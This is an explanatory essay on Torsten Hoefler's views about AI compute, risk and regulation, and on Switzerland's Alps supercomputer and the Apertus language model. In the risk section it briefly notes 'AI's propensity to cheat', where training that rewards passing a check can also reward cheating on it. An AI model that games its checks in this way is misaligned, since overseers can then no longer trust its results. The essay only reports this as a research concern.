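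The same paper gives evidence against the tree search in Hoefler's slides. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search and models that score individual steps, and reported that both were unsuccessful. One reason was that text has far more possible continuations than a board game. R1 instead writes one long chain of reasoning and can go back to correct mistakes. OpenAI has not published enough about o1 to show whether it searches a tree, so Hoefler's diagram is best read as one possible design.

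### Is computation the defining resource?

In early 2024 Hoefler named algorithms, data and computation as the three drivers of AI. At an event in Osaka in January 2026, he disputed the saying that "data is the new oil" and argued that computation had become the defining resource. This account is a paraphrase from *AI at Scale*, a summary by Swissnex, the Swiss science network that hosted him.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives a different ranking in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If "defining" means that larger training runs explain most of the recent progress, this counts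 against Hoefler's view. The evidence comes from one company, but that company has direct knowledge of its own training runs.

Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a laboratory has to try many algorithms to find a good one, and each trial needs accelerators. Hoefler's claim, as Swissnex reports it, was partly about who can push research forward, and he and Kaplan largely agree on that. Hoefler's contrast between data and computation leaves out algorithms, which is odd given his own career. Quantization and better pipelines are algorithmic progress, and they matter because they get more out of the same machines.

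### What he has said about risk

Hoefler's public comments on risk are short and come mostly from interviews about other subjects. The earliest source is Lim's *Defining the Future of AI*, an undated interview. It seems to date from about early 2024, since Hoefler was new in the CSCS post, an appointment Ulmer (2023) reported in August 2023, and he expected the Alps supercomputer "early this year".

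He told Lim that AI is a dual-use technology that people can use for good or harm. Tools for personalized healthcare, for instance, could help someone create biological weapons or harmful chemicals. He compared AI regulation to weapons regulation, which loses its effect if not everyone follows it, but added that AI, unlike weapons, is mainly used for good. He also raised privacy, since personal data can end up in training sets, and bias, which he traced mostly to the data. He said supercomputers could help correct bias by giving more weight to under-represented data, but that finding the bias is mostly a job for data scientists.

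In September 2025, reporters at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum asked Hoefler whether people should fear AI. He was "very optimistic", according to *Computer Scientist Torsten Hoefler Calls for Rethinking Education*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. He wanted work on computational efficiency to continue so that AI could reach human-level intelligence, and added, "But then the question is what does that mean, what happens."

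The danger he described in most detail is to work and training. He said he could program ten times as fast as before and no longer gave his students many of the tasks that AI can do. He asked how anyone could become an expert with "no apprentice work to do". He therefore expected several very good years, with possible trouble "after a decade or so", when today's experts would need successors. He recalled the people once employed as "computers" at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, who lost their jobs to machines and found other work. He warned that AI could affect a much larger part of the workforce.

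That same month, ACM ByteCast listed "AI's propensity to cheat" among the challenges he discussed. This problem is directly relevant to learning with little supervision, because a training method that rewards a model for passing a check can also reward it for cheating on the check.

Hoefler has made no known public statement on superintelligence, losing control of AI systems or pausing their development. He mentioned to Lim that Elon Musk and others had proposed limiting AI capabilities, but he neither supported nor opposed the proposals.

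### Using methods that nobody fully understands

Hoefler told Russo in March 2025 that perhaps the biggest challenge was getting used to the idea that AI methods can work even if nobody fully understands how they reach their results. In Osaka ten months later, he compared AI to early feats of engineering that worked well long before anyone had the theory to explain them. He also suggested, according to Swissnex, that the gap between capability and understanding becomes particularly important as systems scale.

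The two statements are compatible because a method can be useful before anyone understands it, even if that lack of understanding becomes more dangerous as people rely on the method more. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). That may be fine for a research tool whose user checks each result. But at that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day could fail about 3,000 times a day, and without a theory nobody could predict when those failures would happen.

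This distinction separates two of his favourite applications, weather and climate. He told Lim that some deep-learning models predict the weather at a thousandth of the cost of traditional simulations, with comparable accuracy. Forecasters can compare tomorrow's prediction with tomorrow's weather, so they can trust such a model on its record. But he also hopes to use AI to estimate how often strong typhoons will hit places like Singapore in the coming decades, to help decide where to build. Nobody can check that forecast in time, and past accuracy is weaker evidence in a changing climate, so understanding why the model works matters a great deal. His 2025 remark leaves out this difference, so the 2026 one is the better guide.

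### Can national rules work?

Hoefler was at his most emphatic on regulation. Rules that only one country or a few adopt "just won't work", he told Lim.

This argument is most convincing for the biological weapons in his example. Anyone in the world can download an openly released model, so one country without rules could undo the efforts of the others. Strict national rules might also push developers abroad.

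It is too strong as a general claim. A country can control what companies sell on its own market, wherever they are based, as the European Union does with its AI Act. Rules on privacy or automated decisions protect people at home even if other countries have none. Since only a few countries host the leading developers, rules in those countries would cover most frontier AI development. His own comparison with weapons also weakens the claim, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but few would conclude that the treaty has had no effect.

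The only actual rule he discussed with Lim was a then-recent US executive order that required "registration of large AI models based on compute power". President Biden signed it in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times PaLM's total. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was a thousand times lower. President Trump later revoked the order, on January 20, 2025.

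California kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, a September 2025 law that uses it to define frontier models. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below 10²⁶. A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026.

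Hoefler's third era adds another difficulty, because a limit on training compute does not cover inference. Two companies could train identical models just below the threshold, and one could then use a thousand times as much computation per answer to solve much harder problems. Even a worldwide agreement based only on training compute would not account for this difference.

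## What has he done for Swiss AI infrastructure, and how strong is the case for sovereign compute?

CSCS is one of the few public institutions that own a machine that could train a model large enough to reach those thresholds. Its Alps supercomputer in Lugano has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining an accelerator with a general-purpose processor. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), these chips are grouped into 2,688 nodes of four and share a fast network with smaller groups of AMD and older Nvidia chips.

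Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty* reported that in November 2025 Alps was the eighth most powerful supercomputer in the world. It was third in Europe, behind JUPITER in Germany and HPC6 in Italy. In March 2025 Hoefler had told Russo that Alps was Europe's biggest AI-capable supercomputer, but JUPITER, which has more than twice as many Grace Hopper chips, has since overtaken it. The ranking is only a rough guide for AI, because it measures arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and most AI training uses 16 bits or fewer.

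### Hoefler's part in Alps

Hoefler described his role to Lim modestly, saying he was helping Stefano Schuppli, CSCS's senior architect, design the system so that it could train large language models, as well as general-purpose models for weather, climate and health.

The basic plan for Alps predated Hoefler's appointment in 2023. CSCS began moving towards the software design behind Alps in 2017, and the manufacturer, Cray, delivered the first version of its management software in 2020, according to CSCS director Schulthess's April 2026 slides in *Sovereign AI and Data*. Hoefler therefore helped adapt an existing project to AI. He also told Russo that supercomputers like Alps are now based on principles from his earlier research on networks.

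*Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic et al., 2025), which Hoefler wrote with twelve co-authors, describes this adaptation. On older supercomputers, everyone had to use much the same software. CSCS divides the hardware of Alps into virtual clusters, or vClusters, each with its own settings and services. To its users, a vCluster looks like a supercomputer of their own. MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, works with the machine differently from AI researchers, who can bring their software in ready-made packages ("containers") and run it with few changes. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, who heads CSCS's user programme, said that researchers once adapted to the supercomputer and that CSCS now adapts the supercomputer to them (Netzwoche, *Mehr als ein Supercomputer*, 2026).

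### Who gets time on the machine?

ETH Zurich and EPFL, its sister institute in Lausanne, launched the Swiss AI Initiative around the new machine. CSCS gave it ten million GPU hours over twelve months (a GPU hour is one accelerator running for an hour). EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024) lists language models among the uses for this time, along with models for fields such as robotics, medicine and climate science. More than 75 professors had already signed up.

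If all the Grace Hopper chips ran all year, they would provide about 94 million GPU hours, so the initiative's block was about 11% of the total. Its largest project, the language model Apertus, used the time very unevenly. The main training run took about six million GPU hours and at its peak occupied 4,096 chips, or 38% of the machine. This affects other researchers because Alps has had no idle time since it opened, as Schulthess said in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026).

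### Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released two Apertus language models in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Many companies that call their models open publish only the parameters, or "weights". The Apertus team also published the training code, intermediate versions of the models and the scripts that rebuild the training data.

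Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their text. The team checked which sites blocked AI companies in January 2025 and removed those sites from copies of the web going back to 2013. This cut about 8% of the tokens from their main English collection and 4% from the multilingual one.

They also wanted to stop the model from reciting its training text. During training, the program ignores the model's error on about 2% of tokens. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones, so a repeated passage has the same gaps each time. The model never learns the missing tokens, so if it starts reciting the passage, its output diverges from the original. In the team's tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

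Hoefler's documented role in Apertus is small. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list him as one of twelve project advisors but don't describe his advice. They list Schuppli and Schulthess, but not Hoefler, among the contributors to pretraining or infrastructure. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich led the project.

The training run did depend on the kind of engineering Hoefler studies. At times the accelerators carried out many small collective operations, each of which added the fixed delay of sending a message. The engineers combined these operations into fewer, larger ones. On 4,096 accelerators, training ran at 80% of the speed that perfect scaling from 32 would have given.

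Late in the training of the 8-billion-parameter model, the Apertus team switched much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers. Training became 26% faster, but after another 300 billion tokens the model's error had risen so much that the team reverted the change. Hoefler had told Russo that storing selected parameters in 4 or 8 bits made training ten times as fast. The Apertus team used a different method, so its result doesn't refute that figure, but it is a reason not to assume the figure holds for large language models.

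Before the release, the team also tested by hand whether the models would help with dangerous tasks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. They found room for improvement but no reason to delay. These tests matter more for an open model than a closed one, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

In July 2026 the three institutions released Apertus 1.5. It can take in images and audio, work as a reasoning model, and handle texts of up to 262,144 tokens, four times as many as before. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it is the original model trained on a further 2 trillion tokens for the larger size and 4 trillion for the smaller.

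### What does sovereignty mean here?

Hoefler has said very little about sovereign compute. When Russo asked what his ACM prize meant for AI in Switzerland and Europe, he said it validated the ambition of "not letting the United States and China be the only ones" to drive the field. That is an argument for taking part in research. He has not published a fuller case for national ownership of computers, although one would fit his view that computation is now the defining resource.

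Others have made the case for sovereign compute. At the launch of the Swiss AI Initiative, Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, said that science must lead in AI and not leave it to a few multinational companies, because only this could guarantee independent research and Switzerland's digital sovereignty.

Schulthess divides sovereign AI into four parts:

- control of data centres, hardware and software
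- storage and processing of data under the applicable law
- development and training of local models
- authority to operate and govern the systems

He also holds that a country can be digitally sovereign without being autonomous, so Switzerland can decide how it uses AI without making every component itself.

The canton of Ticino shows why it helps to distinguish the four. It uses Apertus to translate official documents, including personal papers at its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. But the canton could get the same protection by running an American or Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. It wouldn't need Alps either, since at 16 bits per parameter the larger Apertus fits on two 80-gigabyte accelerators. Apertus adds knowledge of the training data, good coverage of Swiss languages and a team in Switzerland that can retrain it. The case for a national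 supercomputer therefore rests mainly on training and research, much less on everyday use.

### American chips

Control of hardware is the weakest of Schulthess's four parts. Alps depends on Nvidia and also uses chips from AMD, another American company. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited Swiss imports of advanced AI chips, which Swissinfo called a blow to Swiss research. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, but the episode showed that the US government could restrict a friendly country's supply at short notice.

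Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI centre, told Swissinfo that control over the whole supply chain is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". This is a good argument against seeking autonomy but a weaker one against owning a supercomputer. An export ban would stop CSCS from buying a successor to its current machine, but the chips it already has would keep working. A customer who rents computing time from an American cloud company could lose access overnight.

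Software is easier to bring under control. Schulthess calls the first version of Alps's management software "monolithic and inflexible", and says CSCS has been working to overcome its design flaws ever since. CSCS is now developing an open-source replacement, OpenCHAMI, with American laboratories and other partners, and plans to move Alps to it in 2027.

### The gap in scale

Training the larger Apertus took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted in more detail and got 6.74 × 10²⁴. The extra training for version 1.5 brings this to about 7.6 × 10²⁴, still below the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than five times as much as the original Apertus. The only guide for the newest models is Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of Anthropic's 2026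 releases, which is less than 15 times the total for Apertus.

That gap is smaller than one might expect, but it matters more given how long a training run takes. In the main Apertus run, each accelerator averaged about 310 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the whole of Alps would need more than 11 months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and could do no weather forecasting or other research during that time. A cluster of 100,000 similar accelerators, which Elon Musk's xAI had already built in 2024, would need about 37 days. That would leave the rest of the year for the many smaller experiments that lead to better algorithms.

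Alexander Ilic, head of ETH Zurich's AI centre, told Swissinfo that Switzerland will probably need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. That is growth of 35% to 58% a year. The government has spent about 100 million Swiss francs on Alps and set aside another 20 million for the Swiss AI Initiative through 2028, and the projects need about 10 million more a year for management and energy. Hoefler's methods would get more computing out of that money, but they cannot close the gap with large companies by themselves, because he publishes them and those companies, including Microsoft, which he advises, can use them too.

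### Can a public model keep up?

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Downloads are a weak measure of regular use, so the number of deployments is more informative. These deployments include a version of Singapore's SEA-LION, which adapts models to Southeast Asian languages. The Basel news outlet Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026).

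Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds AI systems, told Ibrahim that it often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages, but finds other open-weight models better at acting as agents. The Apertus team's own tests show the original 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has not used Apertus in client projects. It found version 1.5 more useful and more willing to admit when it lacks information, but still behind commercial models in keeping to the sources it is given. When Liip's system gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population, the fault lay partly with the search software, which had not picked the latest source.

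Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it is consistent with the weaknesses others found. Schlag replies that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), adds that the project trains specialists by letting students work on a modern language model during their studies, which few can do elsewhere.

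This reply is convincing for translation, research and teaching, but less so for programming or agents, where an office that needs good results will still turn to a foreign model. Apertus is at best a fallback there, and only if someone keeps it up to date. Switzerland's Federal Chancellery doubts that this upkeep is sustainable. It told Swissinfo that sovereign technology needs continuous spending on machines and staff, and that open-source models add no stability because volunteers maintain them. The Chancellery is right about the spending, but its point about volunteers fits Apertus poorly, because ETH Zurich and EPFL employ the people who lead it and plan a version 2.0 for 2027.

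### Computing capacity abroad

Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre* summarizes an interview in which Schulthess told the *SonntagsZeitung* that Switzerland will never run sites of several hundred megawatts, as Microsoft and Google do. He proposed placing capacity in Finland, Norway and Sweden, where hydroelectric plants built for mines and paper mills have spare power, and keeping Swiss sites for innovative pilot projects. His model is LUMI, a supercomputer that ten countries including Switzerland set up in a former Finnish paper factory.

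The plan makes sense on cost, but it replaces one kind of dependence with another. Schulthess complained that Switzerland could no longer participate fully in LUMI after breaking off talks with the European Union on a framework agreement. A machine abroad also falls under foreign law, which matters more for medical records than for climate data. Hoefler's group has worked on a technical answer, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. He told Lim that it could help with security in healthcare, but called it a completely new direction. It is still much slower than ordinary computing.

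In May 2026 the Swiss Science Council, which advises the government, also recommended more access to the largest international machines. The council's *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* sets out a system with several levels, from international supercomputers through Alps to regional centres, under a long-term national strategy. An independent board appointed by the government would design it, and permanent funding would replace much of the reliance on short-term grants.

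The Council also wants new governance for CSCS, to ensure that it serves researchers throughout the country. In its interviews, the Council found a perception that the Swiss AI Initiative benefits ETH Zurich, EPFL and their associated institutes more than the nation as a whole. It gives no breakdown of computing hours to test this, but the perception raises the question of who within Switzerland controls the sovereign machine, which the argument about America and China doesn't address.

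### A federation for the climate

Hoefler has said more about sharing computers between countries than about owning them. He told Lim about Earth Virtualization Engines, a project with Asian and European institutions to link supercomputers in a federation for climate simulation. He hoped Asian centres would join and run simulations for their own regions.

The aim is to simulate the climate at a resolution of about one kilometre. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. If the boxes are 100 kilometres wide, a thunderstorm is smaller than a single box, so the model has to estimate its effect with a simplified formula. At one kilometre, it can calculate the larger clouds directly. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so errors in simulating them affect the whole forecast.

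Such detail takes a lot of computation. Halving the width of the boxes gives four times as many columns of air and requires time steps half as long, so the work grows eightfold. Shrinking the boxes from 100 kilometres wide to one kilometre multiplies the work by about a million.

The results are also hard to store and move. Hoefler said that a set of simulations at this resolution can produce more than an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. As a rough calculation, the Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so with 100 layers of air and ten four-byte numbers per box, one snapshot takes up about 2 terabytes. Saving one every hour for 30 years gives more than 500 petabytes, so two simulations exceed an exabyte. The largest storage system on Alps holds 100 petabytes. Sending an exabyte over a link of 400 gigabits a second would take about 230 days, so it is better to leave the data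 where they are and let scientists send their programs there. CSCS already does this on a smaller scale, with storage in Bologna close to the archive of the European weather centre, ECMWF.

Switzerland can do part of this work alone. MeteoSwiss has computed past weather over the Swiss region at a resolution of one kilometre and used the results to develop a machine-learning forecast. Schulthess reports that this forecast is 24 hours ahead of pure simulation in skill. But Switzerland covers less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's surface, and weather crosses its borders. Even the MeteoSwiss simulation relies on ERA5, a global dataset from ECMWF, at the edges of its region.
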